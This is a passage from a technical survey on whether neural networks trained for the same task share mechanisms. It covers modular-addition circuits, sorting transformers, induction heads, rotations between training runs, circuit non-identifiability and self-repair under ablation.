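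A group usually has several basic representations, and a network can use any combination that identifies the answer. The simplest one for shuffles is the "sign", which is 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. It is easy to learn but only narrows 120 candidates to 60. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices and can distinguish all 120.

Across 50 seeds on the five-card task, the most common outcome was a network with two representations, typically the sign and the standard. Other networks learned more representations or different ones. Networks often learned five-dimensional representations when a four-dimensional one would have been enough, so simplicity did not predict the choice well. Chughtai and colleagues also tested seven groups and two architectures, and concluded that all the networks used the same general algorithm. They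 called this **weak universality**, meaning that the same principles recur but each network implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They rejected **strong universality**, the claim that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits.

The Pizza networks vary in a similar way. Yip and colleagues trained 151 of them with the same architecture but different seeds. Most networks relied on three to five frequencies, and across all 151 these were spread roughly evenly over the possible values. A researcher who deleted frequency 12 from one network and found it essential would often find that another network didn't use it.

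Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the shuffling experiment and reached a different conclusion about the shared algorithm. In their account, sets of neurons test simple facts about the result, such as whether a particular card ended up in a particular position. With five cards and five positions, 25 such tests are enough to identify any shuffle. They needed extensive work to understand why the two interpretations differed. The disagreement weakens Chughtai's claim to have found the common algorithm. The variation between seeds is harder to dispute, since it is visible in which patterns the outputs contain.

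### How the training data selects a mechanism

Different training data can also lead two networks with the same architecture to different mechanisms. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a copying task. Each sequence contains filler, a special trigger token, an answer token, more filler, and the trigger again. The network then has to repeat the answer.

In the training sequences, the two stretches of filler always had the same length, so two solutions work perfectly. An induction head copies whatever followed the earlier trigger. A positional shortcut copies the token halfway along, where the answer always sits. With three filler tokens in each stretch, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5. If the stretches have one and five filler tokens instead, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer moves to position 3.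 The induction head still copies the answer, while the shortcut copies the token at position 5.

Kawata and colleagues proved that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, the variety of filler lengths decides which solution wins. If a length ℓ appears with probability q(ℓ), the relevant measure is

R = max(q(ℓ)/ℓ) / Σ(q(ℓ)/ℓ).

R is 1 when every sequence has the same filler length, and about 0.27 when lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common. When R is below a threshold, the trained network handles unequal stretches correctly, and when R is above a somewhat higher threshold, it fails on some of them. Training on each length strengthens a different positional link, such as "from 9, look at 5", so varied lengths divide the signal for the positional shortcut among many links. Every sequence strengthens the same induction rule, whatever its length. Adding more kinds of trigger has the opposite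 effect, because it divides the induction signal among them, and the threshold falls in proportion.

The proof covers a network trained with one large step on each of its two weight matrices, where the input at each position already includes the previous token. Kawata and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way and saw the same trend, with a more gradual transition.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a case where seed and data interact. They trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, each defined by a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. A network can predict well by using a version of the induction head to find what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. It can also memorize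 the K tables and identify which one generated the sequence.

In the second approach, the second attention layer averages over the whole sequence instead of searching for matches, and produces a vector that identifies the chain. The final MLP block then supplies the probabilities for that chain. When Gibson and colleagues transplanted this vector from a chain B sequence into a chain A sequence, the network predicted as if the sequence came from chain B.

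Networks trained on few chains memorized them, while those trained on many formed induction heads. Near the boundary, at K = 94, networks that differed only in seed split into two groups, with few cases in between: some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps. Gibson and colleagues attribute the split to competition between the two circuits, in which the one that predicts better early on receives more of the training signal and leaves little for the other. They tested this by slowing the induction circuit's learning, which roughly doubled the number of chains needed for it to dominate. Helping the memorizing circuit by giving the network the current chain's identity raised the number tenfold.

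Networks trained on between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains first learned the induction head and then, with enough further training, replaced it with memorization. A mechanism found at one checkpoint may therefore be gone by a later one, even though the data has not changed.

### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of the random seed alone determining the mechanism, in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The training data came in the same order in every run, and only the starting weights changed. Every network they compared sorted such lists perfectly.

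Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second layer's attention. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others dropped to almost zero. The researchers call the networks that don't need the second layer's attention "single-stage" and the rest "two-stage". Relabeling cannot explain this difference, because the order of layers is not arbitrary.

The two types also differ on longer lists, which two-stage networks sorted almost perfectly and single-stage networks did not. Single-stage networks have trouble separating numbers that are close together, and this seems to explain the difference, because longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps. Sixteen numbers drawn from 1 to 128 are about 7.6 apart on average, while a list of all 128 has only gaps of 1. In single-stage networks, the one working attention layer spreads over several candidates for the next number,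 and later parts of the network seem to select one. The number of candidates grows with the length of the list. At eight times the training length, that layer gave noticeable weight to 8.7 candidates on average, compared with 3.1 for the same layer in two-stage networks.

In two-stage networks, the first layer appears to handle most of the small gaps, while the second handles the large ones. At medium gaps, the first layer also seems to pass on a rough upper limit for the next number, so the second has fewer numbers to search. The division varied even among these networks, since some seeds needed the second layer for gaps of 1 and others didn't.

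Small changes to the scale of the starting weights determined whether networks became two-stage. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 percent of 100 seeds became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased that share to 100 percent, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. Layers with larger starting weights probably develop structure sooner, so a first layer that starts with larger weights can solve the task before the second becomes useful.

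Single-stage networks did better on longer lists when the task was to find the smallest number, so using more layers does not necessarily make a network more reliable. The failure at sorting also depended on having one head per layer. With two heads per layer, all the networks handled longer lists, whether or not they used the second layer.

These are tiny models, and Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in larger ones trained on natural data. There is some evidence that it does. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared ten runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in seed. All of them completed sentences with the right name 91 to 99 percent of the time. In two runs a single head was enough to carry the answer, but others needed two or three, and in one run the smallest sufficient set found by the search had five.

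### Whether they still share a behavior

One objection is that many of these networks never had the same behavior. The positional shortcut and the induction head give the same outputs on evenly spaced sequences but different outputs on others, so they compute different functions that the training data didn't distinguish. The same is true of the one-head sorting networks. By Bechtel and Mundale's standard of matched detail, each pair has two behaviors, each with its own mechanism. Gibson's networks differ even on their training data, where memorizing gives slightly better predictions.

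The objection is right about those cases, but in others the same behavior does have more than one realizer. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, so a Clock network and a Pizza network that both get every input right always give the same answers, although their confidence may differ. The sorting networks with two heads per layer are another example, because they handled long lists whether or not they relied on the second attention layer. Gibson and colleagues showed that a stripped-down version of the chain-recognizing circuit, given enough capacity and enough different chains, can predict unfamiliar chains about as well as an induction head.

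Nobody can check a language model on every input, so a matching test score leaves both possibilities open. More tests of the same kind may not help. Gatmiry and colleagues trained some networks on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 256, and the single-stage networks made mistakes when all 32 numbers were consecutive. A random list of that length has about a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of containing only consecutive numbers.

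## The case that the difference depends on the level of description

Some of the differences described so far may come from how researchers compare networks. Two groups studied the same card-shuffling task and reported different algorithms. Researchers also disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are two methods of modular addition or one. Supporters of a third view expect many such differences to disappear once researchers choose a suitable level of detail or translate one network's coordinates into the other's.

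### One template for Clock and Pizza

Clock adds the angles of two numbers on a circle, while Pizza averages their positions. Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders of 3 and 5 are enough to find 3 + 5 on a 12-hour clock. They show that the answer leaves 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves 0 when divided by 4, so it must be 0, 4 or 8. Only 8 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder. The method works because 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 share no divisor greater than 1, but 59 is prime and can't be factored this way.

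The approximate version replaces cosets with sets of numbers that produce nearly the same response in a neuron. Suppose a neuron's response to a number t follows a wave of frequency 12, cos(360° × 12t/59). Adding 5 to t moves the wave forward by one full cycle and about 6°, so 3, 8 and 13 get similar responses and belong to the same approximate coset. A neuron of frequency 1 groups 7, 8 and 9 instead. If the answer is 8, adding the two waves, each centered on 8, gives 8 a score of 2. The next-highest score is 1.86, for 3 and 13, while 9 scores 1.28. More frequencies usually widen the gap, because each one groups the numbers differently.

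The proposed algorithm is therefore a template in which a network uses a few random frequencies, builds neurons that pick out approximate cosets containing the answer, and adds up their outputs. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to score the right answer reasonably far above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 59, their bound implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer more than 0.4 above every other answer, where the maximum score is 4. This is consistent with the previous section, where most of the Pizza networks relied on three to five frequencies.

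The proof assumes that the input to each hidden neuron is the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, with the same frequency. To test this, the researchers trained transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers, then replaced the first-layer neurons with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent across a wide range of training settings. The logarithmic prediction also held for prime and composite moduli spanning several orders of magnitude. When the modulus was 66, which is composite, networks tended to learn the frequencies that produce exact cosets. The fit was less simple in the later layers of transformers, where fitting many neurons also required a wave in the sum a + b.

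McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with either a linked list or a queue. They grant that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features that the template requires. Clock and Pizza therefore still differ at the circuit level, below the template. The template also leaves the choice of frequencies open, so researchers can't use it to predict whether deleting frequency 12 would damage a particular network.

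### A shared geometry

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by largely the same group, makes the stronger claim that Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. The argument is based on each hidden neuron's two phases, which are the value of a where its wave in a peaks and the value of b where its wave in b peaks. If the two phases always match, the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency form a flat disc, which is what Pizza produces by adding two points on a circle. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. In both cases, Clock's circle cannot appear at this stage.

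The researchers trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four types and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In transformers, these pairs clustered around a = b, which indicates matching phases. This happened with both normal attention, which was supposed to favor Clock, and uniform attention, which was supposed to favor Pizza. In networks that received the two numbers side by side with no attention, the pairs were widely spread. On a measure of distance between distributions, where 0 means identical, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from the side-by-side networks. The researchers also examined a Clock model and a Pizza model published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in a group of neurons with the same frequency, as expected if their activity formed a disc.

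These results are good evidence that the two kinds of transformer are more alike than their names suggest, but they are not identical. The small gap between their distributions is statistically significant, and some first-layer neurons in the normal-attention networks carry an extra wave in the sum. A shared disc also does not explain why, with only three circles, Zhong and colleagues' Clock network stayed perfectly accurate while their Pizza network did not.

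The side-by-side networks need a looser standard of sameness. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include them by pointing out that a linear map turns the torus into the disc:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄).

The map from the torus to the disc discards information. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are different points on the torus, but both map to the center of the disc. Treating the two shapes as one therefore groups together representations that fail in different ways.

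### Networks that differ by a rotation

Differences can also disappear under a lossless change of coordinates. Every component of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. After absorbing some scaling steps into these matrices, we can rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to compensate, without changing the function the network computes. This is a continuous counterpart of swapping two neurons. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, proposes that separately trained transformers differ mainly by such a rotation.

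McCann finds the rotation with a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Suppose two networks have two-dimensional activations. For three inputs, network A produces (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1), while network B produces (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2). We want to turn B's points by whatever angle brings them closest to A's. For a point (b₁, b₂) in B and its partner (a₁, a₂) in A, the best angle has

- a cosine proportional to the sum of b₁a₁ + b₂a₂, which is 0 + 0 + 0 = 0;
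- a sine proportional to the sum of b₁a₂ − b₂a₁, which is −4 − 1 − 5 = −10.

The angle is therefore −90°, a quarter turn clockwise, which makes B's points match A's exactly. A tool built for A that reads the first coordinate returns 2, 0 and −2 on A. On B it returns 0, −1 and 1 before the turn, and 2, 0 and −2 after it.

With more dimensions, we put each network's activations in a matrix, with one row per input, and find

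R = argmin ‖BR − A‖,

where R can rotate or reflect but not stretch. The solution comes from factoring BᵀA as UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition) and setting R = UVᵀ. Because R preserves all lengths and angles, a good fit is a real constraint. If network B had also doubled one of its coordinates, no choice of R would make the points match.

McCann first studied a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Given a string of three kinds of bracket, it outputs the current symbol, the nesting depth, and whether the string is still valid. Five networks shared frozen input and output matrices, and five more were fully independent. McCann then studied nine runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional stream, which differed only in their seeds.

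McCann compared the runs using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a sparse combination of learned features. An SAE's encoder measures how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per feature. Researchers often compare two models by training an SAE on each and checking whether the decoder directions match. By this standard the runs looked nearly identical. In the toy model's later layers, at least 98 percent of features had a counterpart in the other run with cosine similarity above 0.5, and Pythia's middle layers scored even higher.

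But an SAE trained on one run failed on another. The table gives its reconstruction score and how strongly the activity of individual features correlated between runs. A reconstruction score of 1 is perfect, 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Measure | Toy model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of another run, unrotated | Below 0 at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
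| Reconstruction of another run, rotated | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Feature activity correlation, unrotated | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Feature activity correlation, rotated | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The fitted rotations also looked random. The expected distance between a random rotation in 512 dimensions and no rotation is √(2 × 512) = 32.00, and the average for Pythia was 31.99. Same-numbered coordinates in two runs therefore have no special relationship. Coordinates also drift within a single run. An SAE trained on an early Pythia checkpoint scored −0.86 on the final one, but 0.73 after a rotation about half as large as those between runs.

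### What the rotation leaves unexplained

The 98 percent match is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. A decoder must rebuild its own network's activations, so if those activations point in new directions, the decoder's directions should change too. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 unrelated ones typically has a cosine of about 0.16, yet McCann found averages above 0.9. McCann's explanation that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame doesn't resolve the problem. The SAEs may instead have started from similar weights, with many of their decoder directions moving little in training. In either case, matching decoders are poor evidence that a tool built for one model will work on another.

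The recovery after rotation is also weaker than the reconstruction scores suggest. In the toy model, the SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and pattern of variation as the real activations. A high score therefore shows mainly that the two networks' activations have a similar pattern of variation once aligned. Correlation between feature activities is a stricter test. Rotation raised these correlations a great deal but left them well below the toy model's baseline of 0.96 to 1.00. In Pythia, between 15 and 51 percent of features reached a correlation of 0.5, depending on the layer.

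For localization, the most important gap is at the level of components. McCann aligned the toy networks' weights by searching over head orders, neuron orders, rescalings and rotations, then used the effect of removing each of the ten components (eight heads and two MLP blocks) in one network to predict the effect in the next. Predicted and actual effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, against a target of 0.99 that McCann had set in advance. These were the networks with shared input and output matrices, which should have made alignment easier, and their outputs were almost identical.

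The weights never matched closely either. After the best alignment, the largest average squared difference in any weight matrix was 0.26 to 0.30, compared with a target of 0.001. Part of the mismatch may come from the search, which started from 16 of the 576 possible head orders. But when McCann tried to align weights and activations at the same time, both fits got worse.

If the shortfall is real, these networks share a behavior and much of a representation but depend on their parts to different degrees. An ablation result from one run would then not reliably predict the result in another, even after a careful attempt to match the parts.

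### Testing for equivalence without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva wanted to detect whether networks share an algorithm without first having to propose one, as McCracken's group did. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a fixed level of detail, and its implementations as all the networks that carry it out. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if their sets of implementations lie within a chosen distance of each other.

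Nobody can list every implementation, so the test uses samples. For each of two models, the researchers alter components that don't matter for the task, which produces variants that should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Representations are closer if a linear map converts one into the other with less error. The variant should be closer about half the time if the two models' algorithms are equivalent, and nearly every time if they are different.

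With p₁ and p₂ as the shares of comparisons that each model's own variant wins, the score is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

The score is 1 when both shares are 0.5, 0.5 when both are 0.75, and 0 when both are 1. This score separated the hand-coded sorting networks from the counting ones.

Sun and Toneva also applied it to trained language models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier circuit studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes share one method for this task, and that GPT-2 models share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain. Models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated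 to the algorithm. The hand-coded networks are a cleaner test because networks with the same algorithm varied widely in depth, width and number of heads.

### Descriptions that fit anything

One objection to this approach is that a vague enough description makes any two networks with the same outputs equivalent. Sun and Toneva prove a version of this by describing each network as a single step that turns inputs into outputs. If researchers could choose any level of description after the fact, "same algorithm" would mean only "same behavior", and multiple realization would be impossible by definition.

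Flexible translations create a similar problem even when the algorithm is detailed. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers often translate its activations into the algorithm's variables with an alignment map, then patch the activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. They then found such maps for language models with random, untrained weights. On the name-completion task, the patched outputs matched the algorithm's predictions 100 percent of the time, even though the models couldn't do the task.

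A random network can match an algorithm under a powerful enough map because its activations usually still contain the whole input in scrambled form. The map can unscramble the input and compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself, so the match reflects the map more than the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this problem to arguments that the philosophers Putnam and John Searle made against loose definitions of computation, under which almost any physical object would implement almost any program. It defines implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and *Parasite Features* (2026) uses a similar definition. Rotations are a modest class of translations. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ.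 No set of its neurons corresponded to the intermediate question of whether one pair matched, but rotating one hidden layer revealed the answer.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the triviality that Sutter and colleagues identified, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which small recurrent networks do not always do. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored a variable of this kind non-linearly. The restriction is therefore reasonable for language models at present, though it could hide a shared algorithm that two networks encode in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues could use simpler maps as training progressed, which is one sign that the map's complexity matters, since a trained network seems to do more of the computation itself.

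### What a unification has to predict

A unification is more than renaming if it rules out some networks that behave correctly, as the remainder template does. A network could add modulo 59 by memorizing every sum or by using all 29 available frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers do use all 29, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding layers or learned vectors reduces the count to a handful. The claim that two networks differ only by a random rotation could also have failed, since matching them might have required stretching or a non-linear map.

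A higher-level description should also predict results that weren't used to construct it. For example, the logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies held for moduli of very different sizes. McCann predicts that tools based on activations will transfer between runs better than conclusions based on weights or components, and the toy results support this. Predicting errors would be a harder test. If we delete all but one circle from two addition networks, we can't use the template to predict which sums each will get wrong, because that depends on whether the signal weakens as the inputs move apart. Clock and Pizza differ in this respect, so they are still two mechanisms when the goal is to predict errors.

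The right level of description therefore depends on what someone wants to do. The template is enough to explain how networks can add with so few frequencies. Moving a probe or steering direction to another run requires the rotation between the two models, which researchers have to fit from both models' activations. McCann showed that steering directions don't work as intended without this step, changing Pythia's outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much in other runs as in the original. Disabling a mechanism requires still more detail, including which components carry it and whether others can take over.

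Sun and Toneva suggest that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough, because it is equivalent to the larger Pythia-2.8B on the name task. Doing so would show researchers which steps to look for in the larger model, but not which heads to switch off, since the two circuits don't even contain all the same types of head.

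## The case that location is not unique even inside one network

Skeptics doubt an assumption behind the comparisons so far, that researchers can find where a single network carries out a behavior. Their concern is non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations fit a network equally well by the chosen tests. If several circuits explain one network equally well, a researcher who finds different circuits in two networks may only have picked different options from the same set.

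### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether a behavior can have more than one location in the same network. They used MLPs small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. The networks compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only 0s and 1s.

Researchers can use two strategies to explain how a network produces a behavior. In "where-then-what", they find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then work out its algorithm. In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm and search for parts of the activation space that act like its variables. Neither strategy gave a unique answer when tested. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also fit the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts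 of the activation space.

A network with four hidden neurons is enough to show how this happens. It answers yes when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, by computing

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) + relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and answering yes if y is above 0.5. The value of y is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Of the 15 ways to keep at least one of the four neurons and set the rest to zero, six still give the right answer on all four input pairs. Four of the six only add neurons to a smaller set that already works. The other two are separate pairs: neurons 1 and 2, and neurons 3 and 4. Neuron 1 detects when only the first input is 1, and neuron 2 detects when only the second is. Neurons 3 and 4 count the 1s and cancel the total if there are two.

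Even the circuit made of neurons 1 and 2 has more than one interpretation. Its last step could be read as "answer yes if either neuron is active" or "answer yes if exactly one is active". Both fit because the two neurons are never active together on real inputs.

A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examined which conditions make a circuit unique in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits. If width has the same effect in language models, whose layers have thousands of neurons, unique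 circuits should be rare in them.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for competing circuits in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, using the name-completion task. The researchers treated a circuit as a group of connections between components and set all other connections to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

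The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500 in the model. Each chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Searches without the penalty also produced different circuits. In 20 such searches that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits averaged 987 connections, but only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

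Other search methods were also unstable. One examines attention heads in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues changed the order, they got different circuits from the same network. Another method gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

If two searches of one network can produce circuits that share 4 percent of their connections, then a 4 percent overlap between circuits from two networks is no evidence that the networks differ. Before comparing networks, researchers need to know how much their results vary when they search the same network repeatedly.

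Chen and colleagues go further and argue that these circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active in normal operation, but their own results make this doubtful. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 percent, no better than guessing between two names, even though 93 percent of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working. Either the 96 shared connections are vital to both circuits, or other parts of the network interfere with the second circuit when the first is missing.

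Interference could make two non-overlapping sets of connections each sufficient in isolation, even though the intact network needs both. Suppose five connections contribute 4, 1, 3, 2 and −4 to the right answer, and the network gives that answer if the total is at least 5. The whole network scores 6. The pair 4 and 1 scores 5 on its own, and so does the pair 3 and 2. But removing either pair from the whole network leaves a score of 1, because the −4 offsets most of the remaining pair's contribution.

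Chen and colleagues' theoretical explanation fits this reading. The number of possible sets of connections grows so quickly with the size of a network that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same result. That explains why a search can find many sufficient circuits, but it doesn't show that the network contains many separate mechanisms.

### When later layers make up for the damage

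Self-repair creates a different problem by making even a single component's importance hard to measure. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let the change affect later layers.

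The total effect of ablating a layer was often smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, a response they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together offset about 70 percent of the drop in the answer's score.

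Suppose one head directly adds 10 units to the right answer's score and a second head adds 4. If we ablate the first, later layers restore 70 percent of its contribution, so the score falls by only 3. If we ablate the second, nothing makes up for the loss and the score falls by 4, so ablation ranks the second head higher. In another model, the same two heads might contribute the same 10 and 4 units with no repair, and ablation would rank the first head higher, by 10 to 4. Each head contributes the same amount in both models, and only the later layers' response to ablation differs, but a researcher who compared the rankings would conclude that the behavior had moved from one head to the other.

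The amount of repair isn't constant, so dividing every ablation result by 0.3 would not correct for it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text. Repair varied between heads and, for the same head, from one token to the next. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

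Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Using a rough measure, Rushing and Nanda found that this offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

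### Counterweights that look like backups

A loss of 3 can also come either from a later component that always opposes the head or from one that does nothing until the head is removed, then acts as a backup.

| | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Head's contribution | 10 | 10 |
| Later component's contribution | −7 | 0 |
| Total in the intact model | 3 | 10 |
| Later component's contribution after the head is removed | 0 | 7 |
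| Total after the head is removed | 0 | 7 |
| Loss | 3 | 3 |

With a counterweight, 3 accurately measures what the head adds once the model has responded to it, but with a backup, 3 greatly understates what the head does in the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair comes mostly from counterweights. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They shifted the activity of these neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite kind of statement, instead of deleting the neurons. A backup should stay unchanged until the signal is weak enough to switch it on, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal.

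The responses were nearly linear, and lines fitted at three settings also predicted the responses at settings in between. Of the 81 later neurons and directions that could respond, 52 counteracted the original signal, 16 reinforced it, and 13 showed no reliable effect. Ahmad and colleagues had picked these 81 because their outputs correspond to words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also tested ten heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit, and seven counteracted the original signal there.

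Some opposition between components seems to be normal in many models, but not all. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured whether neighboring layers write in similar or opposing directions in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

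The same ablation may therefore cause different amounts of compensation in GPT-2 and Llama, even if the ablated components do the same job. The pattern can also change within a single training run. In one model, it was absent after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear by 21 percent. Comparing ablation results between those checkpoints could make a component seem to have become less important when only the network's response to the ablation had changed.

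### Redundancy, backups and rival explanations

Researchers may find two circuits, A and B, for one behavior in three different situations, which have different consequences for multiple realizability.

| | In the intact network | After removing A | After removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A and B are both active, and either is enough | B carries the behavior | A carries the behavior |
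| Backup | A carries the behavior | B takes over | Nothing changes |
| Rival explanations | A and B describe the same computation | The behavior may fail | The behavior may fail |

Redundancy is multiple realization inside a single network. For example, the four-neuron network still works if we remove either pair of neurons. A backup is a second realizer that the network doesn't normally use. Rival explanations describe a single mechanism in different ways, so they are not evidence of multiple realization. The five-connection example is a case of this, as are the two descriptions of the last step in the four-neuron network.

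Whether a component counts as redundant or as a backup can depend on the prompts. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, some heads seem to act only after researchers remove the main ones, but Rushing and Nanda report that these "backup" heads also copy names in the intact model on other kinds of text. They suggest that many components can do the same job, and that the first to do it signals to later ones that the job is done.

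### Stricter tests

One reply to the skeptics is that too many explanations pass weak tests. In the four-neuron network, ordinary inputs can't show whether the last step is "either" or "exactly one", but activation patching can. If we copy neuron 1's activation from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), both neurons are active and the network still outputs yes, which rules out "exactly one".

Circuits also overlap more when they must reproduce more of the model's behavior. With one search method, Chen and colleagues required circuits only to choose the right name, and the two least similar circuits shared 6 percent of their combined connections. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34 percent. They suspect that the stricter requirement keeps connections unrelated to the task, which would make the circuits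 look more stable than they are. But a circuit that only picks the right name leaves much of the model's behavior unexplained.

Stricter tests don't guarantee a unique answer. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* formally tested whether each of six published circuits preserved the behavior, contained all of it, and had no unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these standards, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. *How Far Can Observation Take Us*, part of a series of forum posts on small networks, found that comparing inputs and outputs was not enough to single out one circuit, even far outside the training data. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, from the same series, found that counterfactual tests narrowed the candidates further but still left it unclear which connections belonged to the circuit.

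### Removing several components at once

Tests that remove one component at a time can miss redundancy and backups. Chen and colleagues found a clear case of this among three connections in GPT-2. Removing any one of them left accuracy on the name task at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from components already known to be important, because there are too many possible combinations to test them all. For every other head, it measures the effect of ablation with the known components present and again with them removed, then looks for heads whose effect grows. In the earlier table, removing the backup has no effect while the main head is present, but lowers the score by 7 units once that head is gone. Removing the counterweight raises the score by 7 while the main head is present and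 has no effect once it is gone. The method can therefore distinguish these two cases, which look the same when we ablate only the main head.

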